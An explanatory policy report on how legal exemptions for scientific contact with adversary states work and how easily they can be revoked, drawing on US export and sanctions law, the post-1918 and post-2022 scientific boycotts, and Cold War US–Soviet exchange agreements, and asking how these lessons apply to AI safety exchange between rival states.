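# Legal exemptions for scientific contact with researchers in adversary states, and whether they could protect AI safety exchange

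## What a legal exemption for science is, and who can end it

A legal exemption for science, also called a carve-out, is a provision that leaves some scientific activity outside a wider restriction on dealing with a foreign country. A government can forbid its companies to sell machine tools to a rival, freeze the rival's bank accounts and refuse most of its travelers, and still allow a physicist to publish in the rival's journals or answer a colleague's letter. Such exemptions appear in constitutions, treaties, statutes, agency rules and individual permits. Removing some of them takes an act of a legislature, while others can be ended by one official's signature.

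### Five systems of restriction

An American researcher with colleagues in China, Russia or Iran can be subject to five bodies of law, and permission under one does not count as permission under the others.

Export controls restrict goods, software and technical knowledge. For items with both civil and military uses, the American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under these rules, an export need not cross a border. If a professor in California shows controlled chip-design source code to a doctoral student from China, the disclosure counts as a "deemed export" to China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. Americans can still work with these organizations, for example by writing a paper with someone at a listed university,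 as long as they exchange nothing controlled.

Economic sanctions restrict transactions and services. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president block dealings with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring an emergency. Some programs cover whole territories. In October 2026 OFAC counted Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three occupied regions of Ukraine among these, but not China. Other programs target people and organizations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Americans must freeze their property and may not deal with them. Under the Iran program, an American university that lets a student in Tehran take an online course is providing a service to Iran, so it needs a legal basis.

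Visas are the simplest barrier. A consular officer turns down a Chinese scientist's application, and the conference talk does not happen.

Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money. Most now fall under research security, meaning disclosure, funding and screening rules that aim to stop foreign governments from exploiting open research. In a letter of July 8, 2026, the National Science Foundation said it would prohibit the researchers it funds from collaborating with organizations on US government restricted-party lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The same collaboration remains lawful for a colleague who has no federal grant.

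Criminal law on dealing with foreign governments is the oldest of the five and the least used. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a private citizen, without authority, to correspond with a foreign government to influence it in a dispute with the United States. An American professor who advises Chinese officials on how to answer a US demand could in theory violate it. The law matters for Track 2 dialogues, which are policy talks between private experts of rival states, sometimes with officials attending in a personal capacity.

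### Who can take an exemption away

Two exemptions can permit the same conversation but differ in who can stop it. The table lists the exemptions roughly from hardest to easiest to remove.

| Legal form | Who can end it | What ending it takes | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional protection | The courts, or the amending process | A change of doctrine or an amendment | None fixed; usually years |
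| Treaty or UN resolution | A withdrawing party; the Security Council | Formal withdrawal; a new resolution, or expiry of the old one | Whatever the text sets |
| Statute | Congress | A new act, with the president's signature or over a veto | The time a bill takes |
| Regulation | The agency that wrote it | A new rule in the Federal Register | Usually none to the public in this field |
| Presidential directive | The president | Another directive | None |
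| General license | OFAC | A notice of revocation | None |
| Specific license | OFAC | A decision addressed to the holder, or expiry | None |
| Non-enforcement | Prosecutors or the agency | A decision to bring a case | None |

Constitutional protection is the strongest form, but it is slow to use. In 2020, and again in early 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague and exposed Americans who served them to penalties. Gabor Rona, a law professor, sued both times. *Rona v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) recounts that a judge found that the first order probably violated the First Amendment and barred its enforcement against the plaintiffs, and that President Biden revoked it in 2021. Rona and a fellow professor also won against the second order, and wrote in Just Security that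 the judgment let them resume work "frozen for months". *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that a judge extended the protection from the plaintiffs to all Americans only in November 2026. No official can repeal the First Amendment, but a scientist who relies on it may spend a year or two in court first, and a foreign colleague who needs a visa gets little from it.

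How easily an exemption in a treaty or UN resolution can be ended depends on its drafting. A science agreement lasts until one side withdraws after giving the agreed notice. An exemption in a Security Council resolution is harder to remove if it has no end date, since any of the five permanent members can veto its repeal. If it has an end date, any one of them can let it lapse by vetoing its renewal.

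In sanctions disputes, Americans have relied most on statutory exemptions. Congress wrote into IEEPA that the president's power "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" certain activities. These include, according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, personal communication that transfers nothing of value, ordinary travel transactions, and trade in "information or informational materials" such as publications, films and news feeds. The informational-materials exemption, also known as the Berman Amendment, does not cover material that certain export controls already restrict, or acts that the espionage laws forbid.

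The same list also exempts donations of food, clothing and medicine, but the president can stop those donations. To do so, the president must determine that they would seriously impair the handling of the emergency or endanger American forces in or near hostilities. The informational-materials exemption gives the president no such power. The section of a 1994 act that broadened this exemption opens with a passage, quoted in *Legislative History Berman Amendment*, giving the "sense of Congress" that presidents should not restrict educational, informational or cultural exchanges with any country. That passage is an opinion with no legal force, though it sounds like the widest protection for science in American law.

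Exemptions that an agency has made by regulation are one step down. The main one for universities is the fundamental research exclusion, which leaves research meant for open publication outside export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies the exclusion if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS can rewrite this regulation. The policy behind it is NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive that a later president could replace with another directive in a day.

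A license is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. A general license is a standing OFAC permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying, while a specific license goes to one applicant for one activity or series of activities. OFAC may amend or revoke either kind "at any time" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing*, so holders have very little security. UC San Diego warns its staff in *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran*, updated in September 2026, that OFAC may take up to a year to decide on an application for a specific license, and may refuse it.

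Activity that continues because nobody prosecutes it has the weakest protection. No court has ever convicted anyone under the Logan Act, which may reassure the organizers of private dialogues but doesn't protect them legally. Unpublished agency advice is only slightly better, since OFAC states on its website that it can change an unpublished interpretation without first telling the public.

### Why the rules can change overnight

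Most American regulations change slowly because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. A court can strike down the resulting rule if the agency skips a step or reasons badly. Claussen and Meyer (2025) note in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* that courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges during the first Trump administration, mostly on such grounds.

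However, the act makes an exception for "foreign affairs functions", and OFAC's regulations generally place its rulemaking within that exception. When Congress rebuilt the export-control system in 2018, it exempted export-control functions from the notice-and-comment requirement and, with narrow exceptions, from the act's provisions on judicial review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* still requires the president to notify one Senate and one House committee before any amendment to the EAR, but it sets no minimum notice period.

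In early 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to stretch the exception much further by determining, in the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Functions* (2025), that every federal effort to control the movement of people, goods, services, data or technology across the border is a foreign affairs function. Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject this, since courts have always read the exception narrowly. They are probably right, but a defeat for Rubio would do little for scientists facing export controls, because their exemption comes from Congress. It would matter more for visa rules.

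The trade measures of 2025 and 2026 give a sense of how quickly export rules can change. On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations. The rule took effect immediately, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). A month later the government suspended it for a year. ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted with some surprise that the Treasury Secretary was the first to announce the suspension, in a television interview, although the Treasury had not written the rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before that year ran out, extended the suspension by two months. On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a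 rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

China's government can move as fast. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported, with one day's notice, that Beijing would extend its suspension of controls on 16 American organizations by two months. None of these measures was about science, but BIS could amend the fundamental research exclusion by the same procedure and restore it just as quickly.

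### Withdrawal, narrowing and disuse

Contact between scientists can stop in three ways, and it is easy to blame one for the work of another.

In the clearest case, withdrawal, the government revokes or suspends the exemption, as OFAC did in August 2026 with its general licenses for academic exchange with Iran. A withdrawal is dated and documented, and an official is accountable for it.

Narrowing an exemption leaves it in place but reduces what it covers in practice. Sometimes an agency does this by rewriting a definition, but often a separate set of rules restricts what the exemption still allows. The National Science Foundation's letter, for example, doesn't change the fundamental research exclusion in the export rules, so an American may still publish openly with a colleague at a listed Chinese university without an export license. But if the foundation funds the work, the collaboration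 will be off limits.

Disuse is the hardest to see, because the exemption remains intact while people stop relying on it. The usual cause is over-compliance, which means refusing lawful contact because the law is unclear or people fear the penalties. In the ICC cases, for example, OFAC had neither sanctioned any of the researchers who sued nor opened enforcement proceedings against them, according to Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025). OFAC had also stated in August 2024 that Americans do not violate sanctions by engaging in constitutionally protected activity. The two professors in *Rona* still stopped work. Their caution was understandable, because people who misjudge what the First Amendment protects risk penalties under IEEPA. The civil penalty can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater,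 before adjustment for inflation, and willful violation is a crime.

Universities add their own precautions. UC San Diego tells its researchers to consult the export control office before any publishing activity that involves Iran, to find out whether an exception applies. The University of Oregon requires a formal finding that a project counts as fundamental research, and departments cannot make that finding themselves. These precautions are sensible for a university's lawyers, but they require scientists to get permission to use an exemption that was meant to let them work without it.

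A legislature can solve the problem of withdrawal by writing the exemption into a statute, but a statute will not get people to use the exemption. That requires clear guidance or someone willing to bear the legal risk.

### AI safety exchange between rivals

AI safety exchange is contact between researchers or officials of rival states about preventing AI failures and misuse. It consists of quite different things:

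- papers
- talks and private meetings
- the results of tests on AI models, including reports of what went wrong
- code, for instance the software that runs a test
- access to a model, so that the other side can examine it
- visits to laboratories

American law protects a published paper about as strongly as it protects anything, but no exemption was clearly written for access to an unreleased model, which is a service and possibly a transfer of technology.

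Rivals could have selfish reasons to continue such contact during hostility. An AI system that fails or escapes its operators' control in one country can do damage in the other, so each side benefits if the other knows how to prevent this, much as each side in the Cold War benefited if the other had secure locks on its warheads. Hostility makes this more urgent, because governments under pressure deploy systems sooner and are quicker to mistake an accident for an attack. The objection is that safety knowledge can't be cleanly separated from other knowledge about AI. A test that exposes a model's weakness is useful to someone who wants to attack it, and methods for making a model reliable also make it a better weapon. An official who accepts that contact makes both sides safer may still end it because of these risks.

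Exemptions for science may also be vulnerable because canceling a scientific exchange lets a government show that it is doing something, without closing a factory or drawing much notice from voters. If officials reason this way, these exemptions should end early in a crisis, before governments impose restrictions that cost money. If the legal form of an exemption matters more, licenses should end before statutes, whatever their subject. Both predictions could fail if people stop using an exemption that no one has repealed. To test these predictions, we can check whether exemptions for science ended first when relations between two states broke down.

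## Boycotts by scientific institutions: Germany and Austria after 1918, Russia after 2022

A legal exemption does not oblige an academy to invite anyone, or a university to keep a foreign partner. In two of the largest breaks in scientific relations of the past century, scientists' own institutions did most of the cutting. Allied academies shut out German and Austrian scientists for seven years after the First World War, and Western universities, funders and laboratories dropped many of their Russian partners after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. (The US National Academy of Sciences suspended its Soviet exchanges in 1980, and 2026 brought a Chinese call to boycott a leading AI conference.)

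### How the Allied academies built the ban

The quarrel began in October 1914, when 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto denying that Germany was to blame for the war or had committed crimes in Belgium. Scientists also worked on weapons. The chemist Fritz Haber assembled a team to develop poison gas, and the French and Americans soon had chemical weapons units of their own.

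In October 1918, a month before the armistice, the Allied academies met in London. They would not renew personal relations with the enemy "until they renounce the atrocious policy of murders and outrages", according to a cable printed in New Zealand's Northern Advocate (*Scientists' Repudiation*, 1918). Two more conferences followed, in Paris and Brussels, and in July 1919 delegations from twelve Allied nations founded the International Research Council. According to Fox's *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, the council was meant to control international scientific relations through a separate union for each discipline. The French had an especially strong voice in the early discussions, through the mathematician Émile Picard.

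Under the council's statutes, a country had to belong to the council before it could join a union, and the council did not admit the former Central Powers, meaning Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire. The unions had to enforce the exclusion in their own fields. According to Schroeder-Gudehus, in *Vorausgeschickt*, it covered membership, guest lectures, congresses, publication in journals, the exchange of journals, and work in international institutes. The founders also barred the German language. They moved quickly to cover all the natural sciences so that nobody could set up a rival organization that admitted Germans.

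The ban mattered more because neutral countries joined the council. The assembly voted unanimously on July 28, 1919, to invite thirteen more countries, including Switzerland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, according to the notes to the statutes in *International de Recherches Council* (1928). Their academies had old ties with German colleagues and disliked the ban, but most of them joined. A Dutch chemist who wanted a say in international chemistry, for example, had to accept the exclusion before he could argue against it.

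The founders gave a moral reason for the boycott, saying that German scientists had destroyed the mutual respect on which research depends and that only banishment could restore it. They also had a competitive purpose. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013) describes the aim as preventing German scientists and publications from regaining their prewar dominance, and MacLeod, in *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, likewise describes an attempt to replace German predominance with an Allied alternative under American leadership. Germans had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so their competitors stood to gain from their exclusion.

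The ban held well at first. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) cites a 1940 survey which found that German scientists were barred from every international conference in 1919, about 85% in 1920, about 60% in 1921 and 1922, and still about half in 1924 and 1925. Germany had sent 174 delegates to the mathematicians' congress in Rome in 1908. It sent none to Strasbourg in 1920 or Toronto in 1924 because nobody invited them, so a legal right to attend foreign conferences would not have helped.

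### Opposition, repeal and the German refusal

Opposition to the boycott came first from individuals, then from neutral academies, and finally from governments. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1921 that he was "in no circumstances prepared to take part" in a congress that excluded particular countries. Siegmund-Schultze (2011), in *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s*, shows how widely Americans shared this view. American delegates had offered New York for the 1924 congress, but most American mathematicians and politicians would not support a meeting that excluded Germans, so Toronto hosted it instead. No Harvard mathematician attended, though at least one gave a reason other than the exclusion. Even Edwin Bidwell Wilson, an American who had expressed his dislike of German scholarship in print, wrote to Picard asking for an end to the ban.

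Physicists approved statutes for a union in 1923 but informally agreed to leave it almost dormant until Germans could join, according to Navarro's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. In Sydney, the Australian National Research Council voted unanimously in August 1922 for ending the ban, according to the press report *The Ban Should Be Lifted*. That same year, the Allied majority in the International Research Council rejected a proposal from the neutral countries to admit the Central Powers. By September 1925, the physicist Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, were telling a Rockefeller Foundation official that the Scandinavian countries would probably leave the International Research Council.

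The Locarno agreements of 1925 began a reconciliation between France and Germany and opened the League of Nations to the former enemies, which made it hard for the council to keep excluding them. In June 1926, an extraordinary assembly removed the exclusion clause and invited Austria, Bulgaria, Germany and Hungary to join the council.

The German academies declined the invitation to join the body that had excluded them. They wanted recognition and did not see the invitation as recognition. During the boycott, many German scholars had come to see their science as the last source of power left to a defeated nation, and some had organized a counter-boycott. The German government, which now wanted good relations, tried and failed to persuade leading scholars to join. Two prominent Berlin mathematicians, Ludwig Bieberbach and Erhard Schmidt, stayed away from the Bologna congress of 1928, although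 its organizer had worked hard to open it to everyone. They objected, among other things, to an excursion into formerly Austrian territory.

Individual scientists were less stubborn. Germany had 106 delegates at Bologna, the largest group after the Italians. In 1930 the chemists' union gave a German delegation a standing ovation and elected Haber a vice-president. A looser federation replaced the council in 1931, but the German academies refused to join that too. In physics, each union allowed one representative body per country, Germany had two physical societies, and the correspondents had not settled which should represent it when the Nazis came to power. The Allied academies had organized the exclusion in about nine months, but Germany did not formally join some unions until after the Second World War.

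### What the break cost

Iaria and fellow economists have made the most careful attempt to measure the damage. They combined lists of the world's university professors in 1900 and 1914, the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, Nobel Prize nominations, and the text of 2.5 million US patents. They sorted countries into Allied, Central and neutral camps, following the council's classification.

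They first tested whether knowledge still crossed between the camps. For 35,126 papers published from 1905 to 1930, they calculated the shares of references to research from the preceding five years that went to work from the author's own country, from other countries in the same camp, and from the opposing camp. After 1914, the opposing camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, while the share for other countries in the same camp fell by 0.07 on the same measure.

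Iaria and colleagues describe the first figure as a decline of about 85%, but their estimates imply that the opposing camp's share of recent references fell by roughly half, from about 25% to about 13%, which is still a large loss. The three shares add up to about one, so the gap behind the 85% figure widens when authors cite more research from home as well as when they cite less from the enemy. By the same method, they report a 131% decline for the most highly cited research, although no share can fall by more than 100%.

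Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar work much as before, which suggests that they cited less of its recent work because they had not seen it. If spite had been the main reason, citations to older German papers should have fallen too. Library stamps at Harvard also suggest that access was the problem. A German chemistry journal that had arrived 26 days after publication before the war took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 days between 1921 and 1923.

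The second question was whether scientists did worse work as a result. The economists compared scientists who had depended on foreign research with scientists who had not, because everyone's research suffered in the war and a before-and-after comparison would prove little. They defined frontier research as the 1% of papers in a field that were later cited most. They used citations from 1905 to 1913 to measure how much the scientists in each field and country had relied on frontier research from home, from their own camp and from the opposing camp. American biochemists took 32% of their frontier citations from the opposing camp, mostly from Germany, while American biologists took 6%.

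They followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, year by year from 1905 to 1930. The estimates imply that a field like American biochemistry produced 0.15 fewer papers per scientist per year after 1914 than one like American biology, a drop of 33%. For physics in Italy, which had relied even more on the other camp, the implied drop was 55%. The effect was about half as large when they widened the frontier to the top 3% of papers, so losing access to the very best work seems to have hurt the most. Scientists who had relied on the other camp also wrote fewer papers that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new technical terms that later appeared in patents.

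The economists tested whether the war itself could explain their result. The result held when they allowed for different shocks to each field in each camp and year, controlled for war deaths, left out chemists, and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. They also searched more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that the scientists who had relied on foreign work died at a higher rate.

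However, the study's design has a serious weakness for judging a boycott. The output estimates treat everything after 1914 as one period, so they do not separate the four years of war from the seven of exclusion. The citation results do separate them, and the relative fall was slightly larger during the boycott (0.25) than during the war (0.22). But a paper published in 1919 could cite research from as far back as 1915, so some of the war's effect carries over into the boycott years. Output in the dependent fields also had not recovered by 1930, well after the ban had ended. In the estimates based on the top 1% of papers, the difference between relying on enemy research and relying on research from friendly foreign countries was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that losing access to foreign research does lasting harm, but how much of that harm came from the academies'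 ban is unknown.

### Russia after February 2022

The break with Russia began much faster. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The next day the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany, which speaks for the country's main research funders, institutes and universities, recommended immediately freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions and no longer spending German research money for Russia's benefit. The federal research ministry took the same position. Germany kept buying Russian gas into the summer. We would expect this sequence if governments and institutions cut scientific ties first because they lose little by doing so.

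Also on February 25, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its program with Skoltech, a graduate university in Moscow it had helped found in 2011. No law required this, and the State Department did not sanction Skoltech until August 2022. In early March the European University Association suspended twelve Russian member universities after their rectors signed a statement supporting the war.

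Legal restrictions came later and left much scientific contact legal. European Union sanctions adopted on April 8, 2022 barred EU and national public programs from supporting Russian bodies that were more than half publicly owned, so a funding freeze that German organizations had chosen in February became partly compulsory. In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on June 11 telling federal agencies and national laboratories to wind down research ties with institutions affiliated with the Russian government. They could finish projects started before the invasion but not begin new ones. Universities could decide for themselves. Under the fundamental research exclusion, an American professor could still publish with a colleague at Moscow State University. When such work stopped, it was usually because an institution or a scientist chose to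 end it.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is governed by a council of delegates from its member states. Its decisions are therefore partly those of governments, but no sanctions law required its measures against Russia. In March 2022 the council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. In June it announced that it intended to let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and the agreement ended on November 30, 2024. This affected around 500 researchers with Russian affiliations. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, and Russians employed by institutes in other countries could stay. Physicists on the large experiments disagreed for about a year over how to list Russian institutes on their papers. They posted results online but withheld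 them from journals until they agreed to name the Russian authors without their institutes.

Many other Russians continued in a similar way. Employees of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow told T-invariant, in *New "Undesirables"*, that they had kept working with Western universities as private researchers, publishing and attending conferences without naming their employer. A count of joint papers based on printed affiliations will miss such work and overstate the break between researchers. The losses after 1914 are also not directly comparable to Russia's, because a Russian physicist can read a new preprint on the day it appears.

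The informal route became riskier on July 23, 2026, when the Pentagon published an updated list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research. The list includes 13 entire Russian universities, among them Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics. Earlier lists had mostly covered fewer institutions, or particular institutes within them. The list is a condition on funding, so nobody faces prosecution for ignoring it, but American researchers who work with employees of a listed university may lose Pentagon money, even if those employees leave their affiliation off the paper. According to the document, such ties could also count against researchers seeking other federal funds. T-invariant quotes Anton Kapustin, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, who expects universities to be overcautious and to hesitate before admitting doctoral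 students who have published with people at listed institutions.

T-invariant also notes, citing Reuters, that the US administration had by then sharply reduced its enforcement of sanctions against Russia. The rules for scientists were therefore getting stricter while political relations were improving. The law requires the Pentagon to update the list, and such updates can continue regardless of the president's diplomacy with Moscow.

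### The case for a boycott and the reply

There is a strong case for boycotting institutions based on their conduct. Russian universities train engineers for the war and publicly support it. More than 180 Russian rectors signed the March 2022 statement backing the invasion, much as 93 German intellectuals had signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in 1914, and the rector of the Higher School of Economics has met students taking part in the fighting. Working with such a university as usual gives it money and prestige, and signals to Ukrainian colleagues, whose laboratories are under bombardment, that scientists need not concern themselves with the war.

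Critics reply that a boycott also punishes people who had no part in the decision. Thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the invasion, at some risk to themselves, and many worked for the universities that Western partners then dropped. Hardy made this kind of objection in 1921. Albert Einstein did too when he refused to attend the 1924 Solvay Conference in physics because he was the only German invited.

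The 2022 measures are less open to this objection than those of 1919, because most of them targeted institutions and left individuals some room to collaborate. The distinction between institutions and individuals is worth keeping, though it helps theorists far more than experimenters who need a detector. The Pentagon's list weakens the distinction, because listing an institution also affects the people who work there.

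The Allied academies wanted their boycott to reform German science, but it seems to have taught no one anything. It provoked a counter-boycott, and four years after lifting the ban, the chemists gave high office to the man who had pioneered gas warfare. Part of the trouble was that German scientists could do little to end the boycott. The academies had asked for a change of heart, which is difficult to verify, and they eventually relented because of a diplomatic agreement. The German freeze of February 2022 ran "until further notice" and named no condition for ending it. An institution that wants its boycott to influence the other side, and wants to be able to end it, should say at the start what would restore contact.

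## US–Soviet scientific exchange agreements and their suspension

During the Cold War, Soviet scientists could not travel abroad or invite foreigners without official consent, so legal freedom in the US alone would not have kept the two countries' scientists in touch. The two governments wrote scientific contact into formal agreements that specified numbers, topics and end dates. These agreements made regular contact possible for the first time, but they also gave each government an easy way to reduce it. The US government reduced contact in 1980, 1982 and 1983.

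### Quotas, reciprocity and end dates

In the early Cold War, an American scientist who wanted to consult a Soviet colleague first had to find one by reading Soviet journals in a library. Letters could take months. According to Doel's *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (2025), a meeting needed approval from the American's university, the State Department, the colleague's employer and the Soviet authorities.

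The first general exchange agreement, signed in January 1958 and known as the Lacy–Zarubin agreement after its negotiators, covered culture, education and technology. At the Soviets' request, it also provided for an exchange between the two countries' academies of sciences, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). The US government cared more about cultural and informational exchanges, and often withheld approval of technological visits until the Soviets made concessions on those exchanges.

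The academies signed their own agreement in July 1959. Each would send about 20 prominent scientists to lecture over two years, at least half of them academy members. Annexes listed further visits almost one by one. The Soviets wanted 18 one-month visits on subjects such as automatic control and the latest American spectroscopic apparatus, and the Americans wanted 17 on subjects such as radio astronomy and weather prediction. For longer research stays, each side listed six scientists for a total of 32 months. The host paid for lodging and medical care, and the sender paid salaries and the fare to the other country.

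This strict reciprocity gave each academy a reason to honor the other's visits, since it could expect to lose its own if it didn't. But the agreement lasted only two years, and the academies had promised only to "discuss" a further period. The governments' general agreements also came up for renewal about every two years, and each time a government could cut the program without canceling an agreement. The February 1964 renewal took seven weeks to negotiate and substantially reduced the academic exchanges, according to Byrnes's *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976).

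The US and Soviet academies of sciences renewed their exchange agreement ten times between 1961 and 1979. By the mid-1970s, the exchange had grown to 167 person-months of visits a year in each direction.

### The agreements of 1972 to 1974

American and Soviet leaders signed agreements on space, science and technology, health, and the environment at a summit in Moscow in May 1972 (Science News, *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces for science*). By 1974 there were eleven agreements, including ones on energy, agriculture, oceans and artificial hearts. Henry Kissinger, who ran much of President Nixon's foreign policy, had made them a centerpiece of détente, so they were a political display from the start as well as a means of doing research.

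Joint commissions of US and Soviet officials supervised much of the work. Under the science and technology agreement, a commission steered by the White House science office and a Soviet state committee oversaw 11 working groups, according to Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*. This helped Soviet scientists get official backing for projects they already wanted to do. But cooperation did not always depend on an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (1977) noted that the Soviets had joined the Deep Sea Drilling Project before the oceans agreement took effect.

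### Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Sakharov

The exchanges survived the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 with little visible damage. Byrnes counts events there among the tensions that affected the general agreements of those years, but the academies kept renewing their own agreement, and visits of up to a year became common in the late 1960s. The National Research Council's history mentions no interruption over the invasion, and only one partial interruption at any time before the 1990s. It gives no visit counts for 1968 or 1969, so visits could have dipped temporarily.

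Two Soviet actions caused the 1980 break in scientific exchange, and different people responded to each. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 it exiled Andrei Sakharov, a nuclear physicist and its best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky.

The White House acted mainly in response to the invasion. It embargoed grain and technology and greatly reduced funding and support for the eleven agreements, but did not terminate any of them. For example, all activity under the agriculture agreement stopped in January 1980, although the agreement stayed in force. The United States also let the general exchange agreement expire when it came up for renewal that year, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

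In response to the Soviet treatment of Sakharov, the council of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months (Nature, *Hamburg forum a success*, 1980). The first event affected was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, to which the organizers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. The academy let scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to make individual visits. It later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

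Many scientists had wanted the academy to act. In a telegram to the head of the Soviet academy, 85 physicists at Harvard and MIT warned that Sakharov's banishment would seriously damage exchanges, The Harvard Crimson reported. Others declined invitations to Soviet meetings. A symposium at Dubna, near Moscow, normally drew 20 to 25 foreigners, but only four or five had accepted when the organizers canceled it with a week's notice, according to Physics Today. Some scientists disagreed with the boycott. When the climate scientist John Imbrie polled colleagues about a planned symposium in Siberia, one said that war propaganda at home was the greater worry. Four of the group went, although the State Department had unofficially offered them a way to withdraw.

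Individual visits under the academies' program continued but fell to 50 person-months in the early 1980s, about 70% below the peak. The National Research Council attributes the drop to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the program. Politics may have contributed to those cuts, since the government was reducing support for Soviet exchanges generally, but the academy's suspension was not the direct cause.

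### The conference exclusions of 1980

That February, officials also kept Soviet-bloc scientists out of two technical conferences in the United States. One was on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data that then seemed a major breakthrough. The American Vacuum Society (AVS) had organized it as an open meeting in Santa Barbara, California.

Five days before an American Vacuum Society meeting began, the Commerce Department told the organizers that "oral exchanges of information in the US with foreign nationals" counted as exports of technical data. According to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*, this implied that every talk needed an export license and that organizers and speakers without one risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland and China.

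Three Chinese scientists had already left home for the meeting. FBI agents kept them out on the first day, but the State Department did not want to offend Beijing, so officials offered to admit them on the second day if they signed a letter of assurance. Every foreign participant had to sign this letter, promising not to pass on information from the meeting to nationals of eighteen countries, including China. After newspapers reported that the three had signed, the Chinese mission in New York sent agents to arrest them for treason, according to AVS's *60 Years of the AVS*. John Vossen of the society had to tell the mission that they had not signed.

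The State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists for the other conference, which was on fusion research, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982).

The government imposed these restrictions without repealing any exemption. Export controls did not apply to information already in the public domain, but this exemption did not cover new results being presented for the first time at a conference. By 1981 the American Vacuum Society was trying to persuade the government to exempt talks at open meetings, but the controls continued to spread. In August 1982, with less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department blocked presentations at an engineering symposium in San Diego, and organizers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Such disputes led to the Corson report of 1982, a National Academy of Sciences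 study of secrecy in science, and then to NSDD-189, the presidential directive behind today's fundamental research exclusion.

### Martial law in Poland and the lapse of three agreements

In December 1981 the Polish government, with Soviet support, imposed martial law. President Reagan responded in part by letting agreements with the Soviet Union run out, which did not require breaking them or giving notice of withdrawal. The space agreement expired on May 18, 1982, the energy agreement on June 28 and the science and technology agreement on July 7.

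Because the agreements had end dates, the Reagan administration could let them expire, but it did so selectively. It agreed to extend the health and environment agreements, signed at the same summit as the space agreement, to May 1987. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the administration ended talks on renewing the transportation agreement.

The Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, a file of State Department papers, shows how unevenly contact declined.

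| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | Status by early 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed |
| Health and artificial heart (two agreements) | 54% | Extended to 1987 |
| Transportation | 50% | Suspended |
| Environment | 45% | Extended to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force, mostly inactive |
| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed in July 1982 |
| World oceans | 5% | Extended to December 1984 |
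| Energy | 0% | Lapsed in June 1982 |

The department told Congress that total activity had fallen to roughly 20% of the 1979 level. Part of the fall came from the lapse of three of the eleven agreements in force in 1979. But activity under the remaining eight had also declined, and a later status paper described the department as having kept the structure of five of them "while watching them atrophy".

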